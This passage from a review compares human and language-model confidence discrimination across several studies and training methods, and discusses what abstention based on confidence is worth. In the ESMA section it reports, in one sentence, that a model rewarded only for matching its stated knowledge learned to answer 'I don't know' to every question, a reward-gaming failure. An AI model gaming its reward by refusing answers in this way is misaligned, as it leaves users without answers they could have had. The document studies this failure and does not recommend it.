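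Pooling is unfair to people because they use the confidence scale differently. Suppose a cautious person gives 60% to right answers and 55% to wrong ones, while a bold person gives 95% and 90%. Each has a type-2 AUROC of 1. If both get half their answers right, their pooled score is only 0.75, because the bold person's wrong answers have higher confidence than the cautious person's right ones. Repeated runs of one chatbot tend to use the scale in the same way, so pooling lowers their score less.

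The averages may be too high for a different reason. Cash and colleagues used a program called pROC. By default, it sets separately for each set of data whether high or low confidence counts as a sign of a right answer, which turns many scores below 0.5 into scores above 0.5. If they left this setting on, it could explain why Haiku's trivia score is 0.48 when pooled and 0.57 when averaged.

### How much skill there was to monitor

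People got 52% right on both sets of two-choice questions, barely better than guessing. An unbiased ideal observer with that accuracy would have a type-2 AUROC of about 0.52, so the people's pooled scores of 0.50 and 0.52 are close to the best that signal detection theory allows and are almost no evidence of poor self-knowledge. Sonnet's pooled score on the university questions was also 0.52, but it got 64% right, and an ideal observer with that accuracy would score about 0.62. Sonnet therefore fell further short of the ideal observer than people did, even though their scores were equal.

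People and ChatGPT were almost equally accurate in the drawing game, which makes it the fairest comparison of the five. Their pooled scores didn't differ significantly, but people's average score was higher, at 0.83 to ChatGPT's 0.77. The same words were also hard for both, and their average confidence in each of the 20 words correlated at 0.88. Much of both scores may have come from detecting which sketches were unclear.

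Gemini got about 28 of 600 sketches right, and in 11 of its 30 runs it got none. Afterwards, it estimated that it had recognised 72% of the sketches. Its pooled AUROC of 0.74 was still not significantly below people's, because its few right answers tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.62 to 0.85, because there were so few right answers.

### Estimates before and after the task

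In the last three studies, participants also estimated their total before the main round. After they had finished, people's estimates became significantly more accurate in the drawing game, marginally so on the university questions, and not at all on the trivia. Haiku's became significantly more accurate in both of its studies, ChatGPT's and Gemini's never did, and Sonnet's improved in one study and worsened in another. These results are more mixed than Bittel's summary in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article, which reports that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations" afterwards.

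| | Drawings, of 20 | Trivia, of 22 | University, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (actual 12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

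The average estimate fell every time for people and Haiku, and rose every time for ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet. Lowering their estimates helped people in the drawing game, where they had been too high. On the trivia, however, their average estimate fell below 11, the total they could expect from guessing. Sonnet's increase helped on the trivia, where it had been underconfident, but hurt on the university questions.

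The averages don't show that anyone learned from the task, because people may feel less sure after a string of hard questions however well they did. A better test would be whether participants who did badly lowered their estimates more than those who did well. Cash and colleagues suggest that people have cues from experience that models lack, such as how hard it was to think of an answer. That may be true, but Haiku's results show that a model's estimates can change in the same way as people's.

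### GPT-4 and 87 people on Japan

In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about GPT-4. They wrote 20 general-knowledge questions about Japan, each in three forms, for a total of 60. For example, one asked for Japan's largest lake with no options, as a choice of four lakes, and as a yes-or-no question about Lake Biwa. In late 2023, 87 Japanese speakers recruited through two of the researchers' social media accounts answered all 60. GPT-4 answered them 87 times in December 2025. The participants and GPT-4 both rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

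| Form | Who | Correct | Average confidence | Confidence when right / wrong | Type-2 AUROC | Normalised metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice | People | 73% | 72 | 78 / 57 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Two-choice | GPT-4 | 87% | 95 | 96 / 91 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Four-choice | People | 73% | 70 | 77 / 51 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Four-choice | GPT-4 | 88% | 97 | 96 / 99 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Open | People | 52% | 56 | 74 / 36 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
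| Open | GPT-4 | 78% | 93 | 96 / 85 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 was more accurate in every form, and its confidence stayed near 95%. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that it lacks robust metacognitive abilities compared with people, or at least that its metacognitive processes differ significantly from human ones.

GPT-4 was clearly overconfident, but neither its overconfidence, which is a metacognitive bias, nor its narrow range of ratings shows poor metacognitive sensitivity. On open questions, people's confidence was 38 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and GPT-4's was only 11 points higher. Yet the type-2 AUROC was 0.81 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4, which is not a significant difference.

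The overall AUROCs, 0.76 for people and 0.63 for GPT-4, differ only because of the four-choice questions. On the other two forms of question, people and GPT-4 both average 0.755. The evidence that GPT-4 is less sensitive than people therefore depends heavily on its score of 0.40 on the four-choice questions, where it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

That score is based on very few mistakes. At 88% accuracy, GPT-4 got two or three of the 20 questions wrong in each run. If every question had been equally likely to trip it up, the standard deviation of its total across runs would have been about 1.5 questions. It was actually 0.6, so GPT-4 must have missed much the same questions each time. The 87 runs contain about 200 errors, but perhaps on only a handful of different questions.

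Yoshizawa and colleagues treated each run as a separate participant, which produced a p-value of about 10⁻⁵² for the four-choice difference. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 would score badly again on the same 20 questions, but not that it would score badly on other questions. If its true AUROC were 0.75, an estimate from a single set of 20 questions with two or three errors would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, so a score of 0.40 would be unlikely but not impossible.

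GPT-4 may have been confidently wrong about a few facts, or the answer key may have been wrong or out of date on a question or two. Either problem would have caused the same confident answers to be marked wrong in every run. The questions and responses are public, so someone could check this.

The order of the questions may also have helped people. They answered the open form first, then the two-choice form and then the four-choice form, so they had seen each topic twice before reaching the four-choice form. GPT-4 had no memory of the earlier versions.

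### What the information measure adds

Normalised metacognitive information gives a different ranking. GPT-4 did significantly better than people on two-choice questions and significantly worse in the other two forms. The values for both GPT-4 and people are probably much too high, because Yoshizawa and colleagues divided each participant's ratings into "high" and "low" at whichever cut-off gave the most information, and they report no shuffling correction.

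If two of 20 answers were wrong and every answer had a different rating, picking the best cut-off would give an average score of nearly 0.3 even with random ratings. GPT-4's two-choice score was 0.27. Its ratings were bunched together, which reduces the inflation by leaving fewer cut-offs to choose from, but nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the score is due to inflation. The inflation is also larger when errors are rarer, because the measure divides by a smaller entropy, so the inflation would tend to favour GPT-4.

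Two results do support Yoshizawa and colleagues. In the two-choice form, an ideal observer who got 73% right would have a type-2 AUROC of about 0.70, and one who got 87% right would have about 0.83. People did as well as an ideal observer of the same accuracy, but GPT-4 fell 0.10 short, though tied ratings may explain part of the shortfall. Across the 60 questions, the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy was also 0.83 for people but only 0.33 for GPT-4. Part of this gap arises because averaging over 87 people cancels out their individual quirks, while averaging over 87 runs of one model leaves its quirks in place.

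So GPT-4 may have used less of its information than people did, but the claim that its metacognition isn't robust depends mainly on a few questions. GPT-4 was also an old model by the time of the test. It came out in 2023, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Both found that most models were overconfident. Cash and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity in half of their comparisons, and Yoshizawa and colleagues found none in two of their three forms.

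The bigger difference is in people's average AUROC, which was 0.55 on the American trivia and 0.70 on the two-choice questions about Japan. On the trivia they were nearly guessing, while on the questions about Japan they got 73% right and so had more information about which answers to trust. A model equally able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones in both studies would look better than people on the trivia and no better on the questions about Japan. The studies also used different models and different scoring, since Yoshizawa and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each person instead of pooling the data.

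### Similarities and differences

Steyvers and Peters compare people and models more broadly. They say that both tend to be overconfident and can reach similar metacognitive sensitivity. For the claim about sensitivity they cite an earlier version of the work by Cash and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence. Modern models also interpret expressions such as "likely" and "almost certainly" much as people do on average. Training can improve confidence judgements in both people and models.

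Koriat proposed that people feel sure of an answer when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other. Researchers can similarly use agreement between a model's repeated answers as a measure of its confidence.

People and language models also share the *hard-easy effect*, in which they are most overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The study had no human participants, but psychologists have documented the effect in people since the 1970s.

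In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the true age. When the margin was one year, they gave an average probability of 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. Across the whole test, overconfidence rose by 73 points in ordinary chat models and 17 points in reasoning models for every 100-point rise in difficulty.

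People and language models can show the same pattern for different reasons. Michael and colleagues point out that any noisy confidence rating produces a hard-easy effect, because accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

Steyvers and Peters also list differences between people and models. Psychologists usually think that human confidence requires a second evaluation, separate from the process that produced the answer, and models may not make one unless asked. Models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when they interpret an uncertain statement. People judge one another's confidence partly by how long an answer takes, and models probably don't use this cue in the same way.

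Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, had 78 people read confusing sentences, rate how memorable each was, and later try to recognise them. People's ratings predicted their own recognition, but ratings from three GPT models did not predict it. Because the models were rating sentences for people's memory, the experiment did not test whether they can detect their own mistakes. A closer comparison would have been whether one person's ratings predict another person's memory. The intervals for the models are also wide enough to include effects as large as people's.

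### Does a good score show self-monitoring?

Type-2 AUROC compares confidence with correctness but doesn't show where the confidence came from. A model could score well by recognising which questions are hard for language models in general. Its ratings would help people decide which answers to check, but another model could have supplied the same ratings, so the score would not require the model to know anything about itself.

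In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) used a more demanding test. They examined whether a model can assess its own ability on a particular question, in a way specific to that model and without working out the answer. They asked 20 models, yes or no, whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

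Moran and Whiting then asked selected models the same question 20 times per problem and compared each model's share of yes answers with the consensus of all the models. The consensus was better at predicting whether the model would be right in six of seven cases and tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the consensus had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own share of yes answers.

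A model may have self-knowledge even if a consensus of judges predicts its errors better than it does, because averaging many judges cancels out errors that a single judge would repeat. A class of students, for example, might predict a classmate's exam mistakes better than the classmate could. Moran and Whiting ran a second test that avoids this issue. They took cases where one model said it could solve a problem and another said it couldn't, and checked whether the first was more likely to succeed. The relationship was tiny, and it disappeared when the models had similar accuracy.

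Mathematics was an apparent exception, because the reasoning models often solved the problem before they replied. Moran and Whiting asked for these judgements either before a model tried a problem or after it had solved one with extra context. In the second case, they asked whether it could have solved the problem without that context. None of the judgements was about whether a particular answer was right.

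*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests judgements of particular answers. It reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after training for the task, was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. When the two models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting whether either model would answer correctly.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why such tests could miss real self-knowledge. Pairs of their three small models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts another's too. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own internal activity as it processed the question, or from another model's activity. Across all questions, using the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. On questions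 where one model was right and the other wrong, it gave every model an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics.

This is the best evidence here that models have some private information about their own knowledge. The researchers used classifiers to extract this information from the models' internal activity, so the result doesn't show that models use it when they state their confidence.

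In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found information about confidence in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity at the token just after its answer, before any request for a confidence rating had appeared. When they copied the activity at that token from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The activity also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

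Kumaran and colleagues call this sophisticated self-evaluation. The result is evidence against the idea that models make up a confidence rating only when asked, and against the suggestion that they form no second evaluation without a prompt. But a language model's internal activity depends only on the preceding text, so it would have been identical if someone else had written the same answer in the same place. The model is using its own knowledge to evaluate how well an answer fits a question, which need not involve any awareness of having produced the answer.

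*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's, whether or not the answers are correct. If this raises every confidence rating by about the same amount, it is a bias and leaves type-2 AUROC unchanged.

Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour, which is a separate question from whether they can recognise their mistakes, is also divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' forecasts of how they would act were no better than their forecasts for AI agents in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanations did.

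A good type-2 AUROC is therefore evidence of a useful signal, but only weak evidence of self-monitoring. This is also true for people, who judge their answers partly by how hard a question looks. Neither Cash and colleagues nor Yoshizawa and colleagues tested whether a person's confidence predicts their own mistakes better than other people's confidence does. Without that test, a higher score for people than for GPT-4 can't show that only people monitor themselves.

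### What a fair comparison would require

For a fair comparison, people and models would need to answer the same questions in the same order, with the same confidence scale and the same access to their earlier answers. The study should use many questions, since running a model again on the same ones adds little information. With 400 questions and 75% accuracy, one participant's type-2 AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025. The analysis should also allow for the particular choice of questions, and a claim about language models in general would need data from several models.

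Accuracy is the hardest thing to match between people and models. A current model may make almost no mistakes on questions that people get right 75% of the time. For example, Nazzal found that GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on a set of medical cases.

Researchers can match people and models in skill by choosing a type of task on which both happen to be about equally good, as in the drawing game, or by recruiting experts for harder questions. Picking out individual questions that a model gets wrong would be a worse method, because it would fill the test with the model's most persistent misconceptions. Recruiting experts would also address a limitation that Cash and colleagues acknowledge in their own work, which compared average people with the best models. If the task offers a real two-way choice, M-ratio can adjust for any remaining differences in skill.

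A test of self-monitoring should also have each participant rate answers given by others, without knowing whose they are. If people's confidence predicts their own mistakes better than other people's ratings do, and a model's confidence has no such advantage over others' ratings of its answers, that would be a difference in self-monitoring. The comparison would also need current models, because the newest ones in these two studies date from early 2025.

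## Training experiments that try to improve confidence discrimination

Training can make a model's confidence much better calibrated without improving its ability to pick out its errors. Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on school mathematics problems. It got 21% right and had an expected calibration error of 0.75, so its average confidence must have been about 96%. If it had learned to report 21% confidence on every problem, the calibration error would have disappeared, but its confidence still wouldn't have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

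### Why rescaling leaves type-2 AUROC unchanged

Type-2 AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so rescaling that keeps the order can't change it. For example, halving the log-odds of every rating turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%. A right answer originally rated 99% still ranks above a wrong one originally rated 90%, and tied answers stay tied.

Rescaling confidence ratings can change type-2 AUROC if it rounds different ratings to the same number, or if it swaps two levels because the lower one was right more often. Otherwise, type-2 AUROC rises only if the model ranks its answers differently or gets different answers right. If accuracy stays about the same, a rise is therefore stronger evidence of better discrimination than a fall in calibration error.

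Calibration error can also fall during training simply because the model gets more questions right, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes.

The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers is also an unreliable measure of discrimination. In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on science questions, and the gap in log probability doubled from 0.076 to 0.152. Multiplying every log probability by two would also have doubled the gap, without changing how the answers ranked. Meta-d' did not improve, but Cacioli calculated it from relabelled answers and the estimates were very rough, so the experiment can't show whether the model got better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

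### Training on a model's own consistency

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. To set the targets, they had each model answer every training question ten times and counted how many answers matched the most common one. They then calculated how often the most common answer was right across all questions with that level of agreement. If it was right for 35% of the questions with eight matching answers, the target for those questions was 0.35, plus or minus a random amount of up to 0.05.

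The training examples paired this target with the model's own most common answer, right or wrong, so the model had little opportunity to learn new facts. The table shows results on new questions from the subjects used in training. MMLU-PRO is a harder version of MMLU, usually with ten options per question.

| Model and test | Share correct | ECE | Type-2 AUROC | Normalised metacognitive information |
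|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, MMLU-PRO | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| GPT, GSM8K | 21% → 21% | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.16 |
| GPT, TriviaQA | 49% → 50% | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.27 |
| Llama, MMLU-PRO | 38% → 45% | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 29% → 28% | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 64% → 64% | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.13 → 0.16 |

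The mathematics results are the most convincing, because type-2 AUROC rose by more than 0.2 in both models while accuracy barely changed. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-PRO rose by seven points, so part of its AUROC gain there may come from better answers.

GPT's information score on TriviaQA probably exaggerates the improvement. The researchers sorted confidence into bins 0.1 wide, so ratings of 0.90 and 0.95 fell into the same bin. Before training, GPT's ratings clustered around those values, so the bins would have hidden much of the information in them.

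The falls in calibration error also look larger than they would in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the remaining questions harder. On TriviaQA, GPT's most common answer was right for 84% of the full set but only 56% of the test set. Before training, its confidence averaged about 90% on the test questions, so it may have been only a few points too high on the full set.

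In a further experiment, the researchers trained another version of GPT on the raw agreement scores, without converting them to accuracy. Its calibration error was much worse, at 0.23 to 0.37 when it trained on one subject at a time, but its type-2 AUROC was about the same. The conversion changes the values of the targets but keeps their order as long as accuracy rises with agreement.

After training, a single confidence number stated by GPT separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as agreement between ten sampled answers did. The stated confidence had type-2 AUROCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83 on GPT's three test sets, compared with 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 for agreement.

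### New subjects and a different task

Steyvers and colleagues also trained each model on all three subjects together and tested it on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

| Model and test | Share correct | ECE | Type-2 AUROC | Normalised metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, misconceptions | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.19 |
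| GPT, medicine | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| GPT, law | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.07 |
| Llama, misconceptions | 80% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| Llama, medicine | 62% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Llama, law | 56% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

Type-2 AUROC rose in every case, but usually by much less than in the training subjects. On misconceptions, calibration got worse in both models. The models got about 80% of these questions right, a much higher share than in the training sets, so they may have learned confidence levels that were too low for easier material.

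Training on one subject transferred less reliably. After training only on trivia, GPT's type-2 AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but its accuracy fell from 21% to 6%. That rise is poor evidence of better self-knowledge because the set of problems the model got right had also changed.

In the second task, the model saw two questions, picked which one it was more likely to answer correctly, and then answered both. It was trained to pick the question with the higher agreement score. One measure of success, a type-2 AUROC without ties, is how often the model picked the question it got right, among pairs where it got exactly one right.

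Before any training, GPT scored 0.75 on mathematics by this measure, compared with 0.53 for its stated confidence. The pairs were easier than random ones because the two questions always differed in agreement, but the result suggests that GPT had information about its errors that was missing from its bunched ratings. Training barely changed the mathematics score, which was now 0.74, but raised the score on MMLU-PRO from 0.55 to 0.64 and on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.81.

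Training on one task did not reliably improve performance on the other. After GPT was trained only to choose the question it would get right, the type-2 AUROC of its stated confidence fell by 0.02 on the three new subjects, but this test changed both the subject and the task. In the training subjects, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-PRO and slightly on the other two, while Llama's rose on one and fell on two. Training a model to state its confidence had no overall effect on how well it chose the question it would get right.

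Training on both tasks raised the average type-2 AUROC on new subjects by a further 0.03 in each model. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages a shared sense of uncertainty, but Llama was worse at choosing the question with the higher agreement score after joint training than after training on that task alone.

### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used yes-or-no answers instead of numbers. They gave a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer to that question. The model was therefore predicting its own success without seeing the answer it had given. Their main measure compares how often it says "yes" for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong:

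yes/no measure = z("yes" rate when right) − z("yes" rate when wrong)

Their training method, ESMA, uses trial and error on the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to every weight in each copy.
2. Give each copy 256 trivia questions, asking both for the answer and whether it knows the answer.
3. Award one point for a right answer and one for a "yes" or "no" that matches whether the answer was right.
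4. Average the random changes, giving positive weight to those from copies that scored above average and negative weight to those from copies that scored below.
5. Add a small multiple of this average to the original weights, and repeat for 750 rounds.

Both parts of the reward matter. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and to say that it didn't know. When they rewarded only right answers, the yes/no measure rose only from 0.20 to 0.24.

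The table gives results on new trivia questions. The "yes" rates come from the published accuracy and error figures.

| Model | Share correct | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Yes/no measure | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
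| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69% → 76% | not given | not given | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 47% → 59% | not given | not given | 0.21 → 0.88 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% | 0.04 → 0.92 | not given |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% | 0.20 → 0.89 | not given |

The smallest Qwen model gives the clearest result. After training, it output "yes" as often as before for questions it got right but less than half as often for those it got wrong, and its accuracy fell by only one point.

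### Bias and accuracy in the ESMA results

Park and colleagues describe the yes/no measure as controlling for bias, but the measure is type-2 d', which psychologists found unreliable because it assumes two bell curves of equal width. Becoming more cautious is enough to raise the score. In a two-choice task, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 would score 1.12 with a confidence threshold of 0.5, 1.30 with a threshold of 1, and 1.50 with a threshold of 2.

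But caution can't explain most of these gains. Four of the five models with published "yes" rates said "yes" much more often after training. The smallest Qwen model said it less often, but its gain of 0.73 is much larger than the shifts in the example. Type-2 AUROC provides a second check because Park and colleagues calculated it from the probability of "yes" relative to "no", so a general shift towards either word wouldn't change the order of the questions.

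The bigger problem is that accuracy rose by 7 to 16 points in five of the seven models. The 3B Qwen model originally got fewer questions right than the 1.5B one, so it may have known answers that it failed to give in an acceptable form. Correcting the form of its answers could raise type-2 AUROC without changing the model's self-knowledge.

Park and colleagues also trained the 3B model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model's score on the yes/no measure rose from 0.29 to 0.87, while its accuracy stayed at about 35%. Most of the improvement from ESMA is therefore possible without a rise in accuracy, although there is no published type-2 AUROC for the GRPO-trained model to confirm this.

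They also compared ESMA with a method that trains for calibration. On the three smaller Qwen models, that method cut calibration error from 61–80 points to 2–8 but raised type-2 AUROC by only 0.03 or 0.04. Accuracy changed by less than two points.

Other tests looked at whether the ESMA gains carried over to different material:

- **Other trivia collections:** The yes/no measure rose on all three collections for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen models. For the 1.5B model, it went from 0.30 to 1.12 on one collection, while accuracy fell by two points.
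- **A different prompt:** The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know an answer. The share of replies that fitted the model's knowledge rose from 60% to 78% in the 3B model, and by less in the other two.
- **Invented facts:** They taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events and then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, the yes/no measure rose from 0.20 to 0.65 and accuracy stayed at about 51%.

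Park and colleagues' results show better discrimination but not necessarily self-monitoring. They argue that the fictional questions rule out reliance on familiar words, but the model had trained on half of the question-and-answer pairs and got about half of the questions right. If the test included both halves, the model could have done well just by recognising questions it had seen. They also didn't test whether another model's "yes" or "no" would predict the answers equally well.

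### Why examples of low confidence matter

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a training experiment that failed at first but seems to have worked after a change to the training data. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target confidence for each question rose from 5% to 95% with the number of right answers. The preregistered plan trained the model only on questions whose most common answer was right. This made nearly all the targets high, and type-2 AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Training on all 2,000 questions raised it to 0.774. Shuffling the targets among the questions gave 0.501, so practice with the answer format can't explain the gain.

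The successful version also lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, or about 75 fewer right answers per 1,000. This could have raised the score if the model already gave those answers low confidence ratings. If all 75 had stayed right but kept the lowest rating, the published counts would give a type-2 AUROC of about 0.70, so lost accuracy probably accounts for only a minority of the gain. The trained model used only two ratings, 5% and 95%, in almost equal numbers. Nobody has repeated the experiment.

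Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain how a similar shortage of low ratings can hold back reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to favour those with higher rewards. A typical reward for an answer with confidence c is

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This should discourage high confidence in wrong answers, but the model can only learn from ratings it tries. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and the researchers prove that the push towards or away from a rating shrinks with the probability of the model choosing it. When they trained Qwen3 8B with this reward, calibration error fell but type-2 AUROC did not rise.

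Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model learns confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the right ones. Wang and colleagues report better calibration and higher type-2 AUROC, with comparable accuracy, across 16 tests and five reinforcement-learning methods.

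Rewarding a model for how well its confidence matches its results can also improve discrimination in tasks that take many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), four versions of such a reward raised type-2 AUROC early in a task by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for training that rewarded only the output format. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the success rate of 0.057. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the model learning that it rarely succeeded, as the paper notes.

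### Errors that a model repeats

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained a modified copy of each of ten open models to predict how the original would do on multiple-choice questions. This held accuracy fixed, because training could not change the original's answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from confidence stated as a number and the second from a readout of the model's internal activity.

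On questions unlike those in training, the trained confidence mostly followed how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. For Qwen3.5 9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with the strength of this preference and at 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was far too high on questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic problems close to the training set, its correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

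Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, leaving no internal sign of the error. Training on agreement between repeated answers can also miss such errors. If all ten of a model's answers agree, the method of Steyvers and colleagues sets the same target, apart from the random adjustment, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

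## What confidence discrimination is worth to people and systems that use it

The simplest use of a confidence rating is *abstention*, in which a system gives the answers it is most confident about and withholds the rest. Cacioli calculated how much this would help four open models on TriviaQA, using the corrected marks and ranking each model's answers by token-probability confidence. The table converts the published results for three of the models into counts per 1,000 questions.

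| Model | Type-2 AUROC | All answers: right / wrong | More confident half: right / wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.85 | 478 / 522 | 370 / 130 | 47.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.83 | 584 / 416 | 414 / 86 | 58.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | 0.76 | 627 / 373 | 400 / 100 | 62.7% → 80.1% |

Llama base gained the most from abstaining and Gemma the least. But a user would still be better off with Gemma than with Llama base, because the more confident half of Gemma's answers contains more right ones and fewer wrong ones.

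### Why the gain and the final accuracy differ

Suppose a model gets a share p of questions right, and the system gives a share c of its answers. If H2 is the share of right answers that it gives and F2 the share of wrong ones, then

gain in accuracy = p(1 − p)(H2 − F2) / c

The term H2 − F2, which measures discrimination, is 0.53 for Llama base, 0.50 for Llama Instruct and 0.37 for Gemma. The term p(1 − p) is between 0.23 and 0.25 for all three, so the gains differ mainly because of discrimination. Final accuracy is the starting accuracy plus the gain, so a model with a smaller gain can still finish ahead if it started far enough ahead. Gemma's four-point lead over Llama Instruct was not large enough, and Llama Instruct finished almost three points ahead.

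Outside the middle range of accuracy, p(1 − p) matters more. A model with 95% accuracy and Gemma's H2 − F2 would gain only 3.5 percentage points by answering half the questions. That would still cut the error rate among its answers from 5% to 1.5%, so percentage points understate the value of abstention for an accurate model.

Ranking Cacioli's four models by normalised metacognitive information gives the same order as ranking them by gain. With four models, chance would produce a perfect match one time in 24. The match is also partly arithmetic, because the gain and the information measure are both calculated from the same ranking of the same answers. Type-2 AUROC puts the models in the same order too, so the data can't show which measure predicts the gain better. Less accurate models also had more room to improve. Llama base could have gained at most 48 points and Gemma at most 37. Llama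 base achieved 55% of its possible gain, Llama Instruct 59% and Gemma 47%.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) gives a similar result for AI agents, with confidence taken from a second model's token probabilities. Across five datasets, the accuracy gain from accepting only the more confident half rose with AUROC, from 5 points at an AUROC of 0.60 to 30 points at 0.89. The highest final accuracy, 86.7%, came on the dataset with the second-lowest AUROC, because the agent was already right 77.2% of the time. In two of the datasets, including the one with the 30-point gain, the researchers had inserted the errors.

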